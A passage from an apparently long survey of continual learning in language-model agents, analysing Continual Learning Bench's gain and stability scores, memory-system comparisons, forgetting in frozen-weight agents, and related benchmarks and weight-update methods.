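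Meinert and colleagues would report separate measurements instead of one total score, including how quickly the agent recovers from its first shortage, how it handles salty beans with and without water at hand, and whether it can still learn new colours late in life. However, the effects of the beans never change, so the basic test can't show whether an agent can replace outdated knowledge.

There is no evidence yet of how well the test works for artificial agents. Meinert and colleagues have released a version that people can play, but they leave the software for evaluating agents, the length of a run and the comparison of existing methods to future work. They also conjecture that a large enough language-model agent could solve the test with its weights frozen. Such a result would be weak evidence of continual learning, because the agent might have learned most of the solution before the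 test.

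## Measuring how much a language-model agent gains from experience

A language model's weights normally stop changing once its developer releases it. An agent built on such a model can't overwrite old knowledge through training, as a network does on Split MNIST, but it also can't store new knowledge in its weights. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes two other places to keep experience: the context, which is the text the model receives each time it produces an answer, and an external memory, such as a file of notes or a searchable database.

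An agent with frozen weights can still fail to benefit from experience. Its history may grow too long for the context window, a search of its notes may miss the relevant one, or a note may be out of date. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether earlier experience improves an agent's later work, rather than whether it can recall a fact.

### Six sequences of related problems

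The benchmark consists of six sequences, with 301 problems in total. An agent works through each sequence in order.

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can learn | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | Layout and data formats | A migration after question 20 | Unused queries, if the answer is right |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the code and tests are | The repository, after 9 fixes | Unused steps, if the fix works |
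| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels transmitters use | More channels become active | Overlap with the true channels |
| Cohort Studies | 20 sets of patient data | How patients' traits affect survival | Five studies with different variables and biases | Improvement on a simple average |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The opponents' fixed strategies | The opponent, four times | Profit per hand |
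| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and effects of price | Which store's data is visible | Forecast accuracy |

Asawa and colleagues accept a sequence of problems only if it meets three criteria. First, it must have headroom, meaning that agents start well below the maximum score and general training can't supply the knowledge they lack. Second, the problems must share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a database, and working it out must make later problems easier. Third, earlier problems must provide evidence about that structure, such as error messages or failed tests. A sequence of questions from an existing test would usually fail these criteria. They give the example of a mathematics contest, where solving one problem seldom helps with the next.

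Some of the six sequences fit these criteria loosely. The bug fixes come from two public code repositories, tablib and tenacity, which may be in the models' training data. In Cohort Studies, the agent is never told its score, so it can judge its earlier estimates only by comparing them with later data.

Two authors reviewed each sequence, and then two or three domain experts judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours on a round of review. But the experts judged descriptions of the problems, and the paper gives no scores for people who worked through them. The lack of human scores matters most for Cohort Studies, where experts considered the hidden structure learnable but the agents learned little.

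### A database that changes halfway

In Database Exploration, an agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories. Nobody tells it how the database is organized, and the column names are cryptic abbreviations. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it answers correctly after $q$ queries, it scores

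$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15},$$

and a wrong answer scores 0.

One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the experimenters change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place. They split the review dates for musical instruments into year and month columns, and erase 30% of the old dates. They also replace one table and keep an incomplete copy of the original under a new name. A query that worked before may therefore return an outdated or incomplete answer without raising an error. Other knowledge, such as which tables belong to which category, remains useful.

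### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa and colleagues run each agent in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps whatever it gathered on earlier problems. In the stateless run, it starts every problem afresh. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference between the two rewards:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}.$$

Both runs use the same model on the same problem, so the problem's difficulty and the model's ability push both rewards in the same direction. The difference between the rewards therefore reflects the effect of experience, plus chance.

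The six sequences use different scales, so the benchmark divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over a sequence and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum average reward. Forward transfer in Continual World has the same form. If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.00, its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25.

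No learner could reach the maximum. Doing so in Database Exploration would require answering every question correctly, including the first, without making a single query. In Spectrum Monitoring, it would require reporting channels before any transmitter has used them. A normalized gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an agent learned only a quarter of what it could have.

Gain alone also doesn't measure how well an agent performs. An agent that improves from 0.10 to 0.325 has the same normalized gain as the agent above, 0.25, but performs much worse. A third agent that scores 0.70 in both runs has no gain, yet it's the most useful of the three. The benchmark therefore reports reward as well. It normalizes reward in the same way, but subtracts the same baseline for every agent, the stateless score of GPT-5.4. A negative normalized reward means that the agent did worse with its experience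 than GPT-5.4 did without any.

A poor stateless run can make an agent look like a good learner. In Cohort Studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest total gain of any system (0.795) but the lowest total reward (−0.784). Its gain was high because its stateless run scored even lower, at −1.579. The same model without a notepad scored 0.577 in its stateless run. Against that baseline, the notepad agent's gain would have been −1.361.

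Chance may also affect these baselines, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. In Cohort Studies, the five systems built on GPT-5.4 had stateless totals ranging from 0.376 to 1.376, though the surrounding software may explain some of the spread. The margins of error for total gain are identical to those for total reward, so they evidently leave out any uncertainty in the baseline.

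### Full history against memory systems

The simplest system in the comparison keeps the full history of earlier problems in the model's context. The others manage their memory in various ways:

- The notepad system has the model rewrite a set of notes at each step.
- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.
- ACE maintains a "playbook" that it updates after every problem.
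- Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, hold one long conversation and condense it as it grows.

The table gives averages over the six sequences, with five stateful runs per sequence for most systems. Cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| System | Model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
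| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.30 |
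| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The strongest evidence is the comparison with ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The evidence from the other comparisons is weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the gain of full history at the same cost, though with less reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than full history. The gap between full history and Claude Code is well within the margins of error of 3.6 and 5.7 points.

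Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, publishes the public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*. Its raw scores for Spectrum Monitoring match the paper's, but its averages differ somewhat. On the leaderboard, full history and Claude Code tie at 24.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Mem0 leads full history by 22.4% to 18.9% with GPT-5.4. How the leading systems rank on gain therefore seems to depend partly on how the scores are combined.

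The averages also hide large differences between sequences. The next table gives the normalized gain of six systems on each sequence, calculated from the raw scores that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Sequence | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
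| Codebase Adaptation | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Cohort Studies | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Database Exploration | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Exploitable Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales Prediction | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |

Sales Prediction accounts for almost half of the top system's total gain. Without it, that system's average gain falls from 25.4% to 16.3%. In this sequence, the agent sees one store's sales for one year at a time and must forecast demand at all three stores. Files it saves remain available on later problems, so an agent with the "full history" can also keep old sales data and forecasting programs on disk. Its gain therefore doesn't come from its context alone.

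### When experience makes an agent worse

Across the 12 systems and six sequences, 16 of the 72 gains were negative, all of them in Cohort Studies, Exploitable Poker and Codebase Adaptation. Some are small enough to be chance, but others are not. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with a notepad.

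Asawa and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading generalizations and outdated beliefs. In Sales Prediction, one agent scored 0.945 on a year's forecasts and decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. The next year it scored 0.936, decided that it had underestimated the same product, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score was a single number for 75 forecasts, so it couldn't show which forecast was wrong or in which direction, and it supported neither conclusion.

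In Database Exploration, the problem was rigidity. Asawa explains in an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), that some agents worked out the original layout and then struggled to update their understanding of it after the migration, even though the experimenters had told them about the change. Agents also fixated on early patterns that didn't matter.

Written notes may make this worse. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggests that a model may be too confident in a memory file it has written, which makes the file harder to correct than plain context. This is an intuition that the benchmark doesn't test directly. A direct test could give two copies of an agent the same outdated fact, placing it in one copy's notes and the other's history, and count how many wrong answers each gives before it stops relying on the fact.

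An agent can also ignore evidence that still applies. In the 15th problem of Cohort Studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. For 28 of them, the estimates depended on traits missing from the current data. The agent had seen those traits in earlier studies, but it decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave each of them the same three survival rates. Its reward was 0.005, barely better than the simple average.

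### Stability without a retest

Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, such as a new poker opponent, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, where the agent has had some feedback under the current conditions. Write $f_B$ for the share of problems that come first under their conditions, and $\bar r_B$ for the average reward on them. Then

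$$\text{stability} = f_B \cdot \frac{\bar r_B^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_B^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}.$$

Plasticity has the same formula for the remaining problems, and the two parts add up to the normalized gain.

By this measure, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system, while full history and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information after each change.

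However, the formula gives stability very little weight. Suppose an agent in Database Exploration scores 0.2 on every question without experience. With experience, it scores 0.2 on the first question and 0.6 on the other 39, so the migration doesn't lower its score. Its normalized gain is 48.75%, of which plasticity contributes 47.5 percentage points and stability only 1.25. Stability is this low because only questions 1 and 21 count towards it, and no agent has any experience to draw on at question 1.

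Asawa and colleagues report a stability of 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the full history in Spectrum Monitoring, but the formula doesn't allow a value that high. The sequence has three stages in 90 scans, so $f_B$ is 3/90 and stability can't exceed about 4.3%. The reported figure probably leaves out the weight $f_B$, which would make it an average gain after a change rather than a share of the total.

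The split between stability and plasticity also depends on a problem's position in the sequence, not on the knowledge it requires. Asawa and colleagues present the agent's dismissal of 28 groups of patients as a plasticity failure, and the low reward counts against plasticity because the problem was the third of four from its study. Yet the agent failed to use evidence from earlier studies, which sounds like a failure of stability.

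Low stability also doesn't show that an agent has forgotten anything. After nine bug fixes in tablib, Codebase Adaptation switches to tenacity and never returns to tablib. An agent that shows no gain on its first tenacity bug may remember tablib perfectly but have no use for that knowledge in the new repository. An accuracy matrix avoids this ambiguity because it includes retests on the old material.

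Only Exploitable Poker returns to an earlier opponent. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent that calls every bet, 30 against an aggressive one, and then 10 more against the first. It later plays 35 hands against a cautious opponent and 25 more against the aggressive one. The stability score still doesn't isolate forgetting, because it combines the two returning opponents with the new ones. It also counts only the first hand against each, before the agent has seen enough play to recognize an old opponent.

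An agent can have a positive stability score even after forgetting some of what it learned. Suppose experience is worth 2 big blinds per hand by the end of the first 20 hands, but only 1 when the same opponent returns. Stability for that opponent is positive, although half the benefit is gone. A measure like backward transfer, which subtracts the earlier gain from the later one, would be −1. The benchmark records poker profits for each opponent, so researchers could attempt this comparison, but the published tables give only totals for all 120 hands. The agents also had little to forget, since no system's normalized gain in poker exceeded 7%.

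Some other sequences test retention indirectly. In Spectrum Monitoring, the agent must keep reporting channels that have gone silent. In Sales Prediction and Cohort Studies, it must answer questions about stores or patients missing from the current data. An agent that lost its earlier observations would do worse on all three, but its score wouldn't show whether it had lost the information, failed to retrieve it or never understood it.

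### Short sequences and missing systems

The sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer. Asawa cautions that the sequences may be too short to expose the limits of keeping the full history, which stays complete until it outgrows the model's context. The good results for full history are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works for months, which would have to discard or condense much of what it has seen.

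The published results also cover older models. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, and Snorkel AI was working on human scores for some sequences. Asawa says in the interview that Anthropic tested its newer Claude Fable model on the benchmark and that the model outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet, but gives no scores.

Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, a summary of an article by Lance Martin, describes how three models kept notes in Database Exploration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 marked its uncertain notes but verified only 7% to 33% of them, while Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned its findings into reusable rules. If these figures are right, newer models may save fewer false notes. But the summary does not report the gain for any of the three, and the migration can make even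 a correct note wrong.

The first evaluation also included no systems that update their weights, so none of its results measure catastrophic forgetting in the original sense. Asawa expects weight-updating systems to have a higher performance ceiling eventually, but says researchers don't yet know all the ways they fail.

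## How other agent tests treat task order, memory and weight updates

Other tests of language-model agents differ from Continual Learning Bench in how much their tasks have in common, what the agent may keep, and whether they return to old tasks after the agent has learned new ones. Only tests that return to old tasks can measure forgetting directly.

### Sequences with and without something to reuse

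If an agent with a memory does no better than one without, the memory may be poor, or the tasks may have had nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two kinds of task sequence. In a compositional stream, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks can reuse. For example, an agent might write a program that reads dates in one task and need it again to sort log files in another. A naive stream does not guarantee that such reuse is possible. The tasks cover coding, in-depth research and language reasoning, and the main scores measure how much earlier experience helps with later tasks.

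Naive streams did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, while compositional streams, where tasks build on each other, showed clearer differences in how well agents learned. On naive streams and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Both kinds of stream are useful because a memory that helps on compositional streams may hurt performance in a job where tasks don't build on each other.

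A compositional stream tests retention indirectly, since a later task requires the agent to still have the date-reading program. But if the agent fails that task, it may have lost the program or been unable to adapt it. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Its agents learn two basic tasks and are then scored by their success on a related advanced task.

Asawa and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, as a measure of how well an agent acquires skills within one environment. A high score therefore shows that an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment, but not whether it would still remember that environment after learning ten others.

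### Replaying recent successes

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) connects its tasks through a list of named skills. The benchmark has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks that query a knowledge graph. The database tasks draw on 22 skills, such as sorting by one column or filtering by several conditions.

Zheng and colleagues measure how closely two tasks are related by calculating the share of each task's skills that the other also needs. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares $p$ and $q$, or $2pq/(p+q)$. For example, if one task needs four skills and another needs only two of those four, the shares are 50% and 100%, and the score is 0.67.

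The software deletes each database table when its task ends, so only a record of the agent's earlier attempts carries over. Before each task, the agent receives full records of its most recent successes. This is a form of replay, but the old examples go into the model's context instead of its training data. The table shows the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Past successes in the context | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
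|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% | Out of memory |
| 32 | 77% | 42% | Out of memory |
| 64 | 78% | 44% | Out of memory |

Database records are short, so the model could use many of them. Operating-system tasks take more steps, and with 32 records the model did no better than with none. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material and long inputs. The agent receives its latest successes rather than the most relevant ones, so a task about file permissions may come with records about creating user accounts. Knowledge-graph records are longer still, and in a related experiment, 16 of them raised the average input from about 3,000 tokens to 56,000.

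Part of the improvement on databases may have little to do with database skills. Common failures in the benchmark include breaking the required format and never submitting a final answer, and one successful example could teach a model to avoid both. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, scored 74% with no records and at most 76% with them. Among larger models, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 81% to 90% with 64 records, while Qwen2.5 32B fell from 82% to between 71% and 77%.

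Zheng and colleagues reduced the load by dividing the records into groups, running the model once per group and taking a vote. With 16 database records, one per group, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75%, compared with 61% when it received them all at once. The reported input fell from 17,874 tokens to 2,888, but the second figure is evidently for a single group, since one record alone takes 1,773 tokens. Sixteen groups would need about 46,000 tokens, so grouping avoids the memory limit but increases the total number of tokens the model processes.

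These models are small by current standards, and newer ones accept much longer inputs, so replay probably now fails at a different point. The choice of tasks is a more lasting limitation. Asawa and colleagues object that the benchmark relies on predefined, general skills, which a model can learn before the test begins. The experiments also don't return to completed tasks, so they measure how well agents use past experience but don't measure forgetting.

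### Longer sequences of professional work

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write their own skills, which are documents of reusable instructions. The agent works through 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, it receives feedback and may add or revise skills for later use.

A language model identified which tasks might help with others, and the tasks generally run from easy to hard. The overlap in skills was still modest. By one measure, the five tasks before a given task covered 25.7% of the skills it needed, compared with 20.4% in a random order.

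Guan and colleagues compare each agent with a copy that starts every task afresh, much as the gain score does in Continual Learning Bench. Working in sequence helped in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, or 14 if tasks on which the agent or its copy failed to produce a valid answer are left out.

The skills themselves contributed little to the average reward. Guan and colleagues ran two models in three fields under a third condition, in which the agent kept its context and feedback but wrote no skills. The average reward was 0.465 for agents that started afresh, 0.569 for those that kept only context and feedback, and 0.568 for those that also maintained skills. Written skills helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, but context alone was often better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less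 often.

The largest improvement was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions with one exact answer. It also reached 86% when it did not write skills. The agent may have learned medicine from the feedback, or it may have learned the expected answer format. Changing the format halfway through the test could help distinguish the two.

The main comparison does not retest agents on completed tasks. If an agent damages a useful skill while revising it for a new task, its score will fall only when a later task needs the old version.

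*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links its tasks more tightly, in 120 "ladders", each with five assignments from the same job. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, the agent helps a company maintain an old processor design by finding which bug fixes it lacks, measuring the effect of one bug, adapting the fix, checking the design's security and finally writing a notice for customers. Files and application records last for the whole ladder, and the agent's notes and skills can last through all 120, but the model's weights stay frozen.

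Each system took the exam twice. In one run, it could submit each assignment only once and got no diagnostic feedback. In the other, it could revise a failed assignment once, after feedback on which broad category of requirement it had missed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments without revisions and 47.7% with them, and it completed 28 ladders in the run with revisions. Across 17 systems, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

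Because the second run adds both feedback and another attempt at the same assignment, this improvement doesn't measure learning across tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate comparison with agents whose notes are erased before each ladder.

The low completion rates are not clear evidence of poor learning either, because when an agent fails one assignment, all the later ones in that ladder count as failures. In the second run, Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments but only 23% of fifth ones. In ladders where it had passed every earlier assignment, it passed the second to fifth assignments 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time. These rates do not decline steadily, although the ladders that remain are probably the ones that suit the agent best.

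Grading adds some uncertainty. An assignment averages about 27 requirements, and the agent must meet all of them. The AI grader agreed with human judgments on 96.9% of requirements. If its errors were independent and just as common on work that met the requirements, it would wrongly fail a perfect submission more than half the time. Real errors probably cluster in a few difficult assignments, which would make the problem smaller. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. With the same six models, one agent program averaged 28.2% in the second run and another averaged 16.8%.

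The main runs never repeat an assignment that the agent has passed. Later assignments often need earlier results, but the agent can find many of those results in its files. The exam's software lets researchers repeat parts of a ladder or mix several ladders, so they could test retention by repeating an early assignment after many unrelated ones and comparing the result with the agent's first attempt.

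### Forgetting with the records intact

An agent that saves everything can still fail to use what it saved. For example, a bookkeeping agent might learn that client A quotes prices before tax, then work for months with client B, whose prices include tax. When it returns to client A, the original conversation is still on disk, but a search for "invoice prices" may return only recent notes about client B. The memory system may also have treated the two facts as a contradiction and replaced the older one in the agent's notes. Or it may have condensed both into "check whether prices include tax", which omits each client's practice.

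All three failures produce the same wrong invoice. A researcher can distinguish them from a failure of reasoning by putting the original conversation into the agent's context and repeating the task. If the agent then succeeds, it was able to use the information, but its memory system had not supplied it.

In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) measured this kind of forgetting by retesting agents on an old task. The model's weights were frozen, and its memory only grew. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the agent first practised going to objects, picking them up and opening doors. It then practised finding objects. Each task had 200 practice problems and 100 separate test problems.

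After each practice problem, the agent wrote roughly three short lessons. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of storing and retrieving them. The "bundled" version kept each problem's lessons together. The "separate" version stored each lesson on its own and retrieved three at the start of a problem. The "repeated search" version also stored lessons separately, but searched for new ones every four steps. The table gives success rates, with the retest score calculated from the reported change.

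| Memory | Old task, just after practice | Old task, after practising the new one | New task, practised alone | New task, practised after the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled | 65.5% | 65.5% | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Separate | 75.5% | 65.5% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| Repeated search | 70.0% | 73.0% | 48.0% | 45.5% |

With separate lessons, earlier experience raised success on the new task by 15 points, the most of any version, but success on the old task fell by 10 points. The new task filled the memory with hundreds of nearly identical lessons about searching the grid. When the agent returned to the old task, its memory searches often found these instead of the lessons it needed. Hu and colleagues call this memory dilution.

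They present the result as a trade-off between learning and retention, but the agent with separate lessons did worse on both tasks than an agent with no memory, which succeeded on 70% of the old task and 49% of the new one. The 15-point gain was large mainly because it was measured against practising the new task alone, which had lowered success from 49% to 32%. A transfer score can therefore be high because the baseline was low, as can the gain score in Continual Learning Bench.

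The form in which an agent stores experience also affects whether an old task helps with a new one. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the old task was to put an object somewhere and the new one was to put a clean object somewhere. Full records of the old task could mislead the agent because they contained no cleaning step. Adding experience of the old task lowered success on the new one from 80.5% to 71.0% when the agent stored full records, but raised it from 65.5% to 72.0% when it stored short lessons. The final scores are nearly equal, so the two kinds of memory differed mostly in how well they worked before the old experience was added.

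Full records lowered the agent's success by 26 points on problems it couldn't solve without memory, but raised it by about 5 points on the others. An average over all problems would hide this difference, and an agent most needs its memory on the hard problems.

The experiment used one language model, one keyword-based search method and two runs per condition. With so few tests, a difference of four or five points could easily be chance, so the 10-point loss is suggestive but not conclusive. A search method that avoids returning near-duplicates might prevent much of the loss.

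An agent can retrieve the right record and still answer incorrectly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests cases in which an agent's memory conflicts with factual evidence. With the memory system Mem0, accuracy was 70% when the agent retrieved only the evidence, 36% when it retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting memory, and 6% when it retrieved only the memory. In another test, the memory system LightMem retrieved only an outdated record in 71% of cases, and the agent answered 12% of those correctly. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" tended to reinforce its mistakes.

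In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) test what they call selective forgetting, in which an agent must stop using information that is no longer valid. o4-mini did very well when the history was only 6,000 tokens long, which shows that the questions are answerable, but agents struggled with long histories. Telling them explicitly to overwrite old facts helped only slightly. Reviewers of the paper found the task somewhat artificial because it relies on synthetic facts with serial numbers.

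### Scoring a memory that keeps changing

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, adapt backward transfer and forgetting to agents whose weights are frozen. They save the agent's memory at different points and retest it on old problems. Write $A_i(s)$ for the result on problem $i$ after $s$ further memory updates, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one. For a delay of $t$ updates, the scores are averages over problems of

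$$\text{backward transfer: } A_i(t)-A_i(0), \qquad \text{forgetting: } \max_{0\le s\le t}A_i(s)-A_i(t).$$

Backward transfer here is measured from $A_i(0)$, the agent's first attempt, before it has learned anything from the problem. With the usual accuracy matrix, it is measured from just after learning. The earlier starting point can hide a loss of what the agent learned. If an agent fails a problem, learns the answer from feedback, passes a retest and later fails again, its backward transfer is 0 because its last result matches its first, but its forgetting is 1.

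As with image classifiers, comparing the last result with the best one can count luck as forgetting. Suppose an agent with no memory has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. If it attempts each problem once in each of three tests, it will, on average, solve 87.5% of them at least once but only 50% on the last test, so it will appear to have forgotten 37.5% of the problems. Averaging several attempts per test would reduce this error.

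Testing every old problem after every update takes many test runs, so Dong and colleagues retest only at selected delays. They report that many memory methods improve overall accuracy while forgetting a significant amount or making answers to earlier problems worse, so a rise in overall accuracy is poor evidence that a method preserves what it stored.

AgentMemoryBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, also measures these things separately, with five modes that cover improvement, retention, forgetting, generalization and the handling of conflicting knowledge. The tasks include using tools through code, acting in simulated environments, browsing the web and holding long conversations. The benchmark can interleave different kinds of task, so an agent may have to remember a user's preferences while it learns a new procedure. Interleaved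 tasks are closer to ordinary work than finishing one subject before starting another.

Even a retest can mislead if the agent can answer without using its memory. *Streaming Memory Benchmark* separates four stages: forming a memory, managing it, retrieving it and applying it. When researchers split existing tests into a stream without other changes, agents could solve some problems without finding the intended evidence. The benchmark therefore includes misleading records related to the evidence, and its questions are designed so that a correct answer depends on memory.

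Retesting can also be part of how an agent improves. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026) studied programs that repeatedly revise an agent to make it better at computer tasks. The improvements accumulated only when the process included regression control, which guards against changes that break what already worked, much as rerunning old tests does in software development.

### Language models that keep training

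Agents that update their weights can forget in the original sense, by losing old knowledge as they train on new data. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained language models on new facts and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. When training updated all the weights, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89%. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, it fell by 71%.

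Their own method reduced the loss to 11% while learning the new facts equally well. It uses a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active at a time. Training changes only the slots that respond much more to the new fact than to ordinary text. This limits the weight sharing that causes forgetting, much as separate parameters do in image classifiers.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues changed the training signal by using one language model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context. The student produces an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher supplies the new skill in a form close to what the model would already have written, whereas LwF, the regularization method, uses a copy of the network to preserve old answers. Shenfeld and colleagues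 report that their method learned new tasks better than ordinary training on worked examples and forgot much less. One model also learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

In both studies, the researchers chose the new material, so the learner's actions did not determine which facts or skills it encountered next. *Agent-Dice* (2026) studies agents that operate graphical interfaces or use software tools. It combines weight updates from different tasks and reports strong continual learning with few changes to the weights.

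An agent needs broader retesting after a weight update than after it writes a note. A note about invoices can't affect a chemistry answer unless it enters the agent's context, but training on invoices can change weights that the model also uses for chemistry. A fair comparison would therefore retest the earlier tasks and abilities unrelated to them.

### The tests compared

The table compares the main tests by what the agent does, what it keeps, what feedback it receives and whether the test returns to old material.

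| Test | What the agent does | What persists | Feedback | Return to old tasks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCL | Coding, research and reasoning | Memory | – | Mainly measures transfer | – |
| LifelongAgentBench | Runs database, system and graph commands | Records of recent successes | Success or failure | No | 396 to 500 tasks per environment |
| Two-task test by Hu and colleagues | Acts in simulated worlds | Records or short lessons | Results of its actions | Yes | 400 practice problems |
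| ContinualSkillBench | Professional and mathematical tasks | Context and written skills | After every task | Not in the main comparison | 100 tasks per field |
| Continual Learning Exam | Professional assignments with files and applications | Notes and skills throughout, files within a ladder | Pass or fail, plus the type of error in one run | Possible, but not in the main runs | Up to 600 assignments |
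| AgentMemoryBench | Tool use, simulated tasks, web browsing and conversation | Memory of tasks and of the user | – | Measures retention and forgetting | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Explores unfamiliar environments | What it learns within one environment | Progress through stages | No test across environments | – |
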